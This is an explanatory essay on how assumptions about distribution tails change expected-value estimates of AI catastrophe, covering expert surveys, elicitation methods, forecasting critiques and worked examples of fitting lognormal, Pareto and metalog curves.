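# How tail assumptions drive expected-value arguments about AI catastrophe

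## What the calculation needs and where the tail enters

An expected-value argument about AI catastrophe multiplies the probability of a disaster by how bad it would be, then compares the result with the cost of preventing it. The disaster may be anything from an accident that kills thousands to human extinction. The policy being evaluated may be a budget for safety research, a delay in building more capable systems, or a decision to carry on as before. If a measure lowers the chance of losing all 8 billion people from 5% to 4%, it saves 80 million lives on average, and nearly any expense looks justified. If the chance starts at one in a million, reducing it by the same fifth saves 1,600 lives on average.

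The inputs are hard to estimate. There is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, and Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, notes how little empirical data on AI risk exists. People who make the calculation therefore rely on judgement, and a careful judge gives a range, such as a 0.1% to 10% chance of catastrophe this century. The multiplication cannot use a range directly, so someone has to decide how to distribute probability within the range and, harder still, beyond its two ends.

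### Expected values, ranges and tails

The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the average of all its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For outcomes x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …,

E[X] = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

and for a quantity that varies continuously an integral replaces the sum. Suppose an AI accident has a 90% chance of killing nobody, a 9% chance of killing one million people and a 1% chance of killing one billion. The expected number of deaths is 90,000 plus 10 million, or 10.09 million. About 99% of that figure comes from the outcome with a 1% chance.

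A probability distribution assigns probabilities to the values a quantity could take. A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of that probability lies. An elicited range runs from the low value to the high value a person gives when asked to estimate an uncertain quantity, usually the 5th and 95th percentiles. If the top is the 95th percentile, the true value has a 5% chance of lying above it. The tail is the part of the distribution beyond the elicited or observed range.

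Tails differ in how fast their probabilities fall. The normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, has a thin tail, meaning that its probabilities fall at least exponentially fast. Far above its centre μ, with standard deviation σ,

P(X > x) ≈ exp(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)), where z = (x − μ)/σ.

The density of a normal distribution shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance from the mean, so extreme values are very rare. *Extreme proxies for causal identification* (2026) treats the distribution as essentially bounded, since even a million draws are unlikely to include one more than five standard deviations above the mean.

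A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm has a normal one, which tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. The same formula holds with one change:

P(X > x) ≈ exp(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)), where z = (ln x − μ)/σ.

The logarithm slows the fall a great deal. The lognormal has a heavy tail, one that falls more slowly than any exponential.

The Pareto distribution falls more slowly still. Above a starting point u,

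P(X > x) = (u/x)^α.

This is a power law, and a heavy tail that follows a power law is called a fat tail. α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. The mean is finite only if α exceeds 1, and the variance only if α exceeds 2 (Nassim Taleb, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, 2020).

The distributions differ in how much the probability of exceeding x falls when x doubles. On a normal curve centred at zero, doubling x from two standard deviations to four divides that probability by about 700, and doubling it again to eight divides it by about 50 billion. On a lognormal with median 1 and σ = 1, moving from 2 to 4 divides it by about three, from 4 to 8 by a little over four, and from 8 to 16 by nearly seven. On a Pareto with exponent 2, each doubling divides it by four, however large x is.

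Authors define "heavy-tailed" and "fat-tailed" differently. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, treats every fat tail as heavy but classifies the lognormal as heavy and not fat. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, uses the terms interchangeably and counts the lognormal as fat-tailed. When an author claims that a risk has a fat tail, the definition matters because a lognormal always has a finite mean and a Pareto may not.

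The label also does not determine how much the extremes matter in practice. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, an essay on future suffering, suggests measuring this by the share of the expected total that comes from the worst 1% of outcomes. For some standard distributions, that share is as follows.

| Distribution of the loss | Share of the expected loss from the worst 1% of outcomes |
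|---|---|
| Normal, mean three times the standard deviation | 2% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9% |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 10% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37% |
| Pareto, exponent 1.1 | 66% |

A wide lognormal depends on its extremes far more than a Pareto with exponent 2 does, although only the Pareto is fat-tailed.

### Three quantities to estimate separately

A decision about AI needs at least three numbers: the probability of a one-off catastrophe, the size of the loss if it happens, and the benefits given up by avoiding it. People often speak of "the risk from AI" as one number, but a forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% has not said whether it would kill a million people or everyone. Even high estimates of both the probability and the loss don't settle what to do if the only way to avoid the catastrophe is to give up medicines and growth that would themselves save lives.

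In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones treats the probability of extinction, the benefit of AI and the loss from extinction as separate inputs. He tries extinction risks of 1% and 2% for each year of using advanced AI, and says he made these numbers up. For the benefit, he assumes growth of 10% a year. For the loss, he starts from the roughly $250,000 at which Americans value a year of life, about six times what an average American consumes in a year.

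Putting deaths and growth on one scale takes two ideas from economics. The first is the value of a statistical life, the amount people or governments will spend per death averted. As Robinson explains in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, it is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, the value is $14.2 million. That is the current official figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026). Jones uses about $10 million, a round number that is common in the literature but now low.

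Relative risk aversion measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of another dollar; at 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. The higher the number, the less a rich society gains from more growth, and the less extinction risk it should accept in exchange. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, pooled 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and, after correcting for publication bias, found a mean of 1 in economic settings and 2 to 7 in financial ones.

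The benefits given up and the side effects of the remedy are also uncertain. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, notes that buried carbon dioxide might escape, so an analyst has to weigh the tail risks of carbon storage against those of climate change. A pause in AI development may likewise have bad outcomes of its own, and an analysis that includes tail risks only for the AI catastrophe is biased in favor of a pause.

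### Why only the mean of a one-off probability counts

Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the risk of catastrophe is 0% or 10%, perhaps because everything depends on whether a certain method of controlling AI systems works. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the expected loss is

½ × 0% × 8 billion + ½ × 10% × 8 billion = 400 million lives.

A second forecaster, certain that the risk is exactly 5%, also gets 400 million. The two should make the same choice if they face a single decision. When the loss L is fixed, E[p × L] = L × E[p], so the expected loss depends only on the mean of p and not on the rest of its distribution.

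Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, made this argument about failures of nuclear power plants. Howard treats uncertainty about a probability as uncertainty about a "definitive number" that a person would adopt as the probability if they learned it. To be consistent, the person must then use the mean of that number for a single event, rather than the median, which others had suggested. The two can be far apart. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 30%, has a median of 0.1% and a mean of about 3.1%.

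*The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox*, a draft essay on the probability of AI doom, illustrates the same averaging with a coin of unknown bias. The probability of heads on the next toss is found by multiplying each possible bias by how plausible it is and adding up the results. If every bias is equally plausible at first and the coin then lands heads three times in three tosses, the most plausible bias is 100% heads, but the probability of heads on the next toss is 80%.

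The rule has conditions that arguments about AI often fail to meet. It holds for a single event, but a yearly risk is a series of events. If the risk is certainly 5% a year, the chance of catastrophe within twenty years is 64%. If the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 10% a year, the chance is only 44%, because half the time there is no risk in any year. Howard shows that the probability of repeated events depends on more than the mean of the distribution. An analyst who cares about the next twenty years should therefore average the twenty-year probability rather than the yearly rate.

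The spread also matters again when forecasters can wait for information. Suppose the loss is 100 units and a safeguard that removes all the risk costs 3. Both forecasters expect to lose 5 units without the safeguard, so both would buy it. If a test could first reveal the true risk, the forecaster who thinks 0% and 10% are equally likely would need the safeguard only half the time. The test would save that forecaster 1.5 units on average, so it is worth up to 1.5 units. It is worth nothing to the forecaster who is certain the risk is 5%.

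Lastly, the loss has to be fixed, or at least unrelated to the probability. Imagine two equally likely worlds, one with a 2% chance of losing 1 billion lives and the other with an 8% chance of losing 7 billion. Multiplying the average probability by the average loss gives 5% of 4 billion, or 200 million lives. The true expected loss is 290 million, because the larger loss goes with the larger probability. Jones observes a similar link on the benefit side, where AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the cases where it could raise living standards most.

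### Why a range does not fix the mean

Even if only the mean matters, the tail affects the calculation, because the forecaster gave a range and the mean computed from it depends on the tail assumed.

If the earlier range of 0.1% to 10% gives the 5th and 95th percentiles, many distributions fit it, with means from about 0.6% to 14%. Adding a median of 1% narrows the possible means only to between about 1% and 10%. Much of the remaining gap comes from the shape of the distribution inside the range, which further questions to the forecaster can determine. The rest comes from the top 5%, where the forecaster has said only that the risk exceeds 10%.

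Suppose the middle 90% of the distribution averages 2%, which contributes 1.8 percentage points to the mean. The bottom 5% contributes at most 0.005 points, whether the forecaster puts the risk there at one in two thousand or one in a trillion. If the top 5% averages 12%, it adds 0.6 points and the mean is 2.4%. If it averages 50%, because the forecaster's worst case is a world in which nobody can control advanced AI, it adds 2.5 points and the mean is 4.3%. A policy worth adopting only when the risk exceeds 3% would be rejected with the first tail and recommended with the second. A reversal is a change in the recommended policy that comes only from swapping one tail for another that fits the same elicited range.

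A probability cannot exceed 100%, so the top twentieth of the distribution can add at most 5 percentage points to the mean.

### The race between probability and damage

The size of the loss has no such limit near the elicited range. A person may estimate that an AI disaster, if one comes, would kill between ten thousand and ten million people, but the world holds 8 billion. Above the estimated range, larger losses become less probable, but each counts for more in the calculation. Weitzman describes this as a race in the extreme tail between falling probabilities and rising damages.

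Weitzman's own example is climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. He fits a normal and a Pareto curve to the same two points, a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chances of at least 6°C are still fairly close, 2% under the normal and 6% under the Pareto. The chance of at least 10°C is 7 in 10 million under the normal and 1.4% under the Pareto, about 20,000 times as high. Data near the middle of the distribution would hardly help in choosing between the two curves.

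A fat tail in the cause does not guarantee a fat tail in the loss. Weitzman points out that a standard damage formula of the time puts the cost of 10°C of warming at only 19% of world output, and that with damages this mild, even the Pareto curve has little effect on policy. The calculation depends on the tail of the final loss, after every step from cause to harm. Perrier makes a similar point about AI, that knowing the distribution of a system's parameters does not automatically reveal the distribution of catastrophic risk.

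If losses follow a Pareto distribution, the tail exponent α alone determines whether the size of the loss grows faster than its probability falls. We can divide the possible losses into bands whose upper limit is twice their lower limit: 1 to 2 million deaths, 2 to 4 million, and so on. From one band to the next, the size of the loss doubles and the probability shrinks by a factor of 2^α, so each band contributes 2^(1−α) times as much to the expected loss as the previous one. Thirteen bands cover the range from one million deaths to roughly the world's population. If α is 2, the last band contributes about a four-thousandth as much as the first. If α is 1, all thirteen contribute equally, and if α is 0.5, the last contributes 64 times as much as the first.

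Corral describes a lognormal distribution with a large spread as a sort of power law whose exponent slowly rises as the values grow. If losses follow this distribution, the damage can grow faster than its probability falls for many doublings. Eventually the probability falls faster, so the mean stays finite.

If the Pareto exponent is 1 or below, the expected loss is infinite unless the analyst sets a cap on the loss, such as the number of people alive. Weitzman argued in the 2009 paper that introduced his "dismal theorem" about unbounded catastrophes that an analyst can cut off a thin-tailed distribution at some distant point and still have a good approximation. There is no general guarantee of this with fat tails, and the expected loss may depend on where the analyst makes the cut.

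## Asking people for probabilities and ranges

People's answers about AI risk depend on the exact question. In the AI industry, people often exchange a single figure called p(doom), a best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some of them mean literal human extinction and others include the collapse of civilization.

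Formal surveys set different thresholds too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, counts more than one million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, as catastrophic. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys and forecasting tournaments usually ask about the death of more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. A 10% chance of passing the study's death threshold means at least 100,000 expected deaths, compared with at least 80 million for the institute's threshold.

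### What to ask for

A question about a catastrophe should state the harm, the deadline and what people do about the risk in the meantime. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, objects to a single p(doom) for this reason and favors a separate probability for each response society could choose. Analysts need these separate numbers because a policy's value depends on the difference between the risk with it and without it. When the MIT and Queensland researchers asked in this way, experts saw a chance of catastrophe above 10% over five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk if nobody acts, and in 5 of 24 if people adopt pragmatic safeguards (University of Queensland, 2026).

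For a quantity such as the number of deaths, the analyst can fix the probability and ask for the value: "What number of deaths has only a 1-in-20 chance of being exceeded?" The answer is the 95th percentile. Changing the chance to 1 in 2 gives the median, and changing it to 19 in 20 gives the 5th percentile. Alternatively, the analyst can fix ranges of values and ask how probable each range is. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares the two formats, using simulated data and 1,147 people who completed five surveys. The results suggest that asking for percentiles is the more reliable way to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

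In either format, people's answers understate their uncertainty. Soll, Palley and colleagues found in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people judge roughly correctly how much a quantity varies, but fail to widen their answers to allow for being wrong about where its center lies. They know they are unsure about the center, but do not know how to include that uncertainty in the distribution. An analyst should therefore suspect that more than 5% of the probability lies above a stated 95th percentile. If the true share is 15% and the average loss above that point is unchanged, the tail contributes three times as much to the mean.

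Asking a forecaster about the extreme helps more than asking further questions about the middle of the distribution. Suppose a forecaster's 95th percentile for deaths in an AI disaster is 10 million, and the analyst asks for the chance of more than one billion. If the answer is 0.01%, the probability has fallen by a factor of 500 while the loss has grown by a factor of 100. A Pareto tail through those two points has an exponent of 1.35 and a finite mean. If the answer is 1%, the exponent is 0.35 and the mean is infinite unless losses are capped. Without a cap, the mean is finite only if the answer is below 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, so the forecaster has to distinguish between probabilities that all feel like "very unlikely".

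### How the form of the question moves answers near zero

The Forecasting Research Institute tested how well people estimate probabilities alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It surveyed 912 college graduates, who first estimated the risks as percentages. Williams, a co-author of the institute's write-up, says they came largely from the UK and the US. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

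| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

With 8 billion people alive, the AI figures correspond to 160 million expected deaths in the first format and about 270 in the second.

The institute changed both the odds format and the examples at once, so either could have caused the fall. People may favor whole numbers between 1 and 99 when they answer in percentages, and think of lotteries when they answer in the form "1 in X". The examples may have taught people what small probabilities look like, or given them small numbers to copy. Answering a second time may also have had an effect. Separating these explanations would take at least four groups: percentages and odds, each with and without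 the examples.

Some evidence suggests that the examples affect people's answers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described another follow-up in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the institute removed the rarest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger could not tell whether they were badly calibrated or only trying to say that the risk is very low.

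The fall in the median also overstates the fall in the mean. If one respondent in a hundred still answered 10% in the second format, the mean would be at least 0.1%, whatever the other 99 answered. A few people whose answers stayed high can therefore largely determine the result of a calculation that uses the mean, even if everyone else lowered theirs.

When Karger gave the interview, nobody had run the same comparison on experts or on superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute employee expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are more comfortable with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still change an estimate by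 a factor of several hundred.

The institute has since studied how to ask about rare events. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes its plan, which starts from an older finding that people mostly treat tiny probabilities as zero but overweight them when asked about them. By September 2024, Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading an experiment on this problem, and the first few hundred participants had forecast more accurately under some formats than others.

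Researchers can test whether examples of other risks improve people's probability estimates by asking about events whose frequency is known. Karger tried this on the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000, closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. Examples therefore don't always lower estimates, but Karger did not yet know whether they help on average.

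### What experts currently estimate

The tournament produced the best-known estimates from before the recent advances in AI. The median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

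The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes as 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers they gave from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The experts considered two scenarios for 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers; with rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table compares their medians with the tournament's for a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

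| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The table does not show that experts have become less worried, because the groups in it are different, and 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long been concerned about AI risk.

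Each 2026 row assumes a scenario, so neither is an overall probability. A person who gives 2% for one scenario and 10% for the other, and thinks the two are equally likely and the only possibilities, has an overall risk of 6%. The panel's earlier work does not provide the scenario probabilities needed for this calculation. In it, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. That is a forecast of a vote, not the probability of rapid progress, and the institute reworded its report after readers pointed out the difference.

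All these figures are medians. The mean is usually higher, because a few people give very high answers and nobody can answer below zero. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years. The median was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. The lower half of respondents averaged at most 5%, so the upper half must have averaged at least 23.8%.

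The median and quartiles of a group's answers are a poor guide to its mean. Among the tournament's AI experts, the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 3%, with a quarter answering 0.25% or less and a quarter 12% or more. Given those figures, the mean could be anywhere from about 4% to 29%, depending on what the top quarter answered. For the MIT and Queensland project, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* does chart the mean probability of catastrophe in each risk area, based on answers from more than 270 experts. But its threshold for catastrophe is much lower, so those means aren't comparable with the figures in the table.

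Some of the disagreement is about when a catastrophe might happen. In a later project, the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. Their estimates rose to 40% and 30% when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including the loss of half the population. An analyst who counts only harm before 2100 would therefore find the groups 250 times apart, even though their longer-term, broader estimates are close.

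### Whether such numbers can inform policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, they ask how a forecaster could justify one to a skeptic. Car insurers can point to past accidents, and astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit by combining physics with thousands of observed small impacts. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no accepted theory, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and their estimates differ by orders of magnitude. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament participants' explanations, they found speculation instead of the quantitative models they had hoped for.

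They add that a good track record cannot show who is right about rare events. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it takes on the order of 100 million forecasts to tell them apart with the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It takes about a trillion with the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome.

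Their conclusion is about legitimacy as much as accuracy. They argue that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would therefore have governments choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development. They do not object to forecasting AI milestones, and Narayanan co-authored the paper that introduced the expert panel.

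The argument about track records is weaker than it seems, because the figure of 100 million forecasts assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions and that only 1% of those questions concern rare events. If both answer the same questions, and every event has a true probability below 1%, luck affects their scores in much the same way, and fewer than two thousand questions are enough to tell them apart. Researchers can therefore find out who overestimates rare events in general. The objection still holds for AI, because researchers cannot show that skill at forecasting lightning and bee stings carries over to it.

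Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules inflate the estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who answers 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has reason to give a higher probability. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, the score rewards a forecaster for reporting the mean of an uncertain belief, even where the median might seem more natural. The mean is the right number for a one-off catastrophe, so reporting it does not inflate the estimate.

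Narayanan and Kapoor would sooner trust superforecasters than AI experts, because research on forecasting has found that domain experts do worse than trained forecasters. Good evidence shows that people can forecast unusual political events. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes four years of tournaments funded by US intelligence, in which one team studied over a million forecasts on subjects from pandemics to leadership changes. On AI, however, the record so far favors the experts. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters in the institute's tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later occurred, while experts gave 24.6%. These were forecasts of milestones, a kind that Narayanan and Kapoor accept, and the result is a reason not to treat the superforecasters' lower estimates of catastrophe as more reliable.

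The best reply to the objection is that a government cannot avoid making a forecast. Karger argues that decision-makers already rely on implicit forecasts, and that writing them down lets others see where they disagree. Suppose a policy would cost $1 trillion and halve the risk of extinction. At $10 million per life, 8 billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, so the policy is worth its cost if the risk is above 1 in 40,000. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, without having to defend that estimate.

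A reader commenting on the essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that restricting AI would increase it. The reader added that a policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

The public's median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI was 2% with one form of the question and 1 in 30 million with another. These estimates lie on opposite sides of the 1-in-40,000 threshold, so the form of the question alone could reverse the decision. Karger advises adding uncertainty to the model to allow for this. An analyst who does so may find that the policy passes at one end of the range and fails at the other. In that case, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a survey median cannot justify the policy, but it cannot justify rejecting the policy either.

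### Answers of 0% and 100%

Some superforecasters in the tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero. Taken literally, that answer removes extinction from the expected-value calculation, however large the loss. It also means no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability by the strength of the evidence, and any multiple of zero is zero.

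An answer of 0% is better read as "below the smallest number I would bother to write". On a form that accepts only whole percentages, that could be anything under 0.5%, and a 0.5% chance of losing 8 billion lives is an expected loss of 40 million. The analyst should ask whether the risk is below 1 in 1,000, then below 1 in a million, and stop when the person can no longer answer. If it is too late to ask, the analyst should run the calculation at both zero and 0.5%. People who picked the lowest number on the institute's list have likewise given an upper limit on the risk rather than an estimate.

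Rounding matters much less near the top of the scale, where replacing 99.5% with 100% raises the expected loss by only half a percent. The analyst needs to know whether any policy would change a forecaster's answer of 100%. A forecaster who thinks the world cannot prevent the catastrophe will say 100% with or without a safeguard, so on that view the safeguard saves nobody. But if the forecaster thinks the world could prevent it and won't, the answer may be 100% without the safeguard and 60% with it, in which case the safeguard would save 3.2 billion lives on average.

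## Fitting a distribution to the range

An expert gives two or three percentiles, but the calculation needs a whole distribution. Suppose an expert estimates how many people an AI-caused disaster would kill if one happened, and gives 1,000 as the 5th percentile, 100,000 as the median and 10 million as the 95th. Infinitely many distributions fit those answers. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) illustrates the problem with a normal distribution and two heavier-tailed ones that all fit the same expert's answers but have very different tails.

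### Three curves through the same points

Each answer in the example is a hundred times the previous one, so the three are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and the arithmetic is simple. Any loss above 8 billion deaths counts as 8 billion.

The simplest curve is the log-uniform, which spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of the loss. A disaster is then as likely to kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people as between 10,000 and 100,000. The expert's middle 90% covers four factors of ten, so the whole distribution covers 4/0.9 = 4.44 factors of ten, centred on 100,000. It runs from a = 600 to b = 16.7 million, and

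mean = (b − a) / ln(b/a) = 16.7 million / 10.2 = 1.6 million.

For the lognormal, the 95th percentile of the logarithm lies 1.645 standard deviations above its centre. Therefore

σ = ln(10 million / 100,000) / 1.645 = 2.80

mean = 100,000 × exp(σ²/2) = 5.0 million.

The cap lowers this to 4.7 million.

The log-Laplace consists of two power laws that meet at the median. Above the median its tail is a Pareto:

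P(X > x) = ½ × (100,000/x)^α.

This has to equal 5% at 10 million, so 100^α = 10 and α = ½. An exponent below 1 makes the mean infinite without a cap. With median m and cap c, integrating the probability of exceeding each level from zero to c gives

mean = √(mc) − m/3 = 28 million.

Half of that figure comes from a 0.18% chance that the disaster kills everyone.

| | Log-uniform | Lognormal | Log-Laplace |
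|---|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile | 1.3 million | 660,000 | 400,000 |
| 99th percentile | 15 million | 67 million | 250 million |
| Chance of more than 1 billion deaths | 0 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Expected deaths | 1.6 million | 4.7 million | 28 million |
| Part from losses up to 10 million | 0.98 million | 0.62 million | 0.47 million |
| Part from losses above 10 million | 0.65 million | 4.1 million | 27.8 million |
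| Share from losses above 10 million | 40% | 87% | 98% |

Below the 95th percentile, the curves' contributions differ by a factor of about two, and the log-Laplace contributes the least. The expert was not asked about the range above it, where the log-Laplace contributes over 40 times as much as the log-uniform. At a fixed price per life, the most anyone should pay to prevent the disaster rises 17-fold from the first curve to the third.

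Asking the expert for the 75th percentile would not settle which curve to use in the tail. Even if the expert answered 660,000, exactly the lognormal's figure, the analyst could still follow the lognormal up to 10 million and the log-Laplace above that, and the expected loss would be 28.4 million.

Asking the expert about a point farther out, such as the 99th percentile, does separate the three curves. Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, suggest a similar check. If the expert's answer lies beyond the fitted curve, the analyst moves to the next family in order of tail weight. They rank the families by a measure that uses only the points between the 12.5th and 87.5th percentiles, so the order is only a rough guide to what happens far outside the range. Even with a 99th percentile, the expected number of deaths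 remains very uncertain, because the worst 1% of outcomes accounts for 66% of expected deaths under the lognormal and 91% under the log-Laplace.

The expert may also not be able to place the percentiles that precisely. According to *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, analysts often expect experts to judge probabilities only to within 0.05, which is as large as the entire upper tail. Suppose the expert's 1,000 and 10 million are really the 10th and 90th percentiles. A lognormal through them has a capped mean of 27 million, so an error of five percentage points at each end changes the capped mean about as much as replacing the lognormal with the log-Laplace.

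### Common families and their tails

A normal distribution is a poor choice for this example. Fitted to the two ends of the range, it has a median of 5 million deaths, fifty times the expert's, and a 5% chance of a negative number of deaths. It also puts the chance of more than 20 million deaths at about 1 in 2.5 million. A normal distribution makes sense for a sum of many small independent contributions, but deaths in a disaster are not independent, because one failure may kill a million people at once.

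The death toll is closer to a product of factors, such as the number of systems affected, the number of people exposed to each and the share who die, which favors the lognormal. The lognormal must also fit the expert's three answers. Vivarium's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, documentation for a simulation tool, advises checking that the central estimate is close to the geometric mean of the ends. Here √(1,000 × 10 million) is 100,000, so the lognormal passes. But this checks only the middle of the curve, and the log-Laplace passes too.

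Analysts often use a beta distribution for an uncertain probability because it stays between 0 and 1, but its upper tail is thin when the probabilities are small. If a beta is fitted to the earlier range of 0.1% to 10% for the risk of catastrophe, the chance that the risk exceeds 30% is about 1 in 13,000. With a lognormal fitted to the same range, the chance is 1 in 130. An expert who takes seriously the possibility that nobody can control advanced AI should check what the beta implies about that possibility before accepting it.

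The beta nevertheless has the higher mean, 3.2% against 2.7%, because its median is about 2% and the lognormal's is 1%. A policy worth adopting only if the mean is above 3% would therefore be worth adopting under the beta but not the lognormal. This disagreement comes from the middle of the distribution, so asking for the median would resolve most of it. In *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* (2020), analysts asked medical experts for a median as well as a 5th and a 95th percentile. The betas they fitted to all three answers were narrower than those fitted to two.

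A plain Pareto doesn't fit the disaster example because a curve through the median and the 95th percentile rules out fewer than 25,000 deaths, and the expert put a 5% chance on fewer than 1,000. The log-Laplace fits because it adds a second power law below the median. Its exponent of ½ still comes from only two of the expert's answers. An analyst with records of past disasters could instead fit a power law to the data.

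### Flexible curves

Some newer distributions take the expert's percentiles as their parameters, so they pass through the answers without a compromise. The best known is the metalog, which the decision analyst Thomas Keelin introduced in 2016. It gives the value Q(u) below which a share u of the probability lies:

Q(u) = a₁ + a₂ logit(u) + a₃ (u − ½) logit(u) + a₄ (u − ½) + …, where logit(u) = ln(u/(1 − u)).

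With three answers, the analyst uses three terms and solves three equations for a₁, a₂ and a₃. Perepolkin and colleagues warn that the result is not always a valid distribution. In the disaster example it is invalid because Q(u) falls over part of the range, which would put the 20th percentile below the 10th.

The natural remedy is to fit the metalog to the logarithm of deaths. Because the three answers are evenly spaced there, a₃ is zero and

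a₂ = ln(100) / logit(0.95) = 4.605 / 2.944 = 1.56.

The fitted curve is a log-logistic, whose tail is a power law with exponent 1/1.56 = 0.64. Its mean is about 16 million with the cap and infinite without it. A metalog's tail falls exponentially on the original scale, so an analyst who takes logarithms to repair an invalid fit also changes a thin tail into a fat one. *Keelin (MetaLog) distribution*, a page in the manual for the modelling software Analytica, describes optional lower and upper bounds, and an analyst who sets no upper bound here gets the infinite mean.

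The Myerson distribution starts from a normal curve and stretches it to match three percentiles. For the disaster example, it reduces to the lognormal. Replacing the normal curve with a logistic one gives what Perepolkin and colleagues call "slightly heavier tails". That description is fair for many uses, but on a range as wide as this one, the replacement produces the log-logistic again and raises the mean from 5 million to infinity before any cap. Using a Cauchy curve instead gives a log-Cauchy, whose tail falls more slowly than any power law. It implies a 2% chance that the disaster kills everyone, and about 180 million expected deaths. Perepolkin and colleagues advise against the Cauchy version because of an odd spike near its lower end, not because of its heavy tail.

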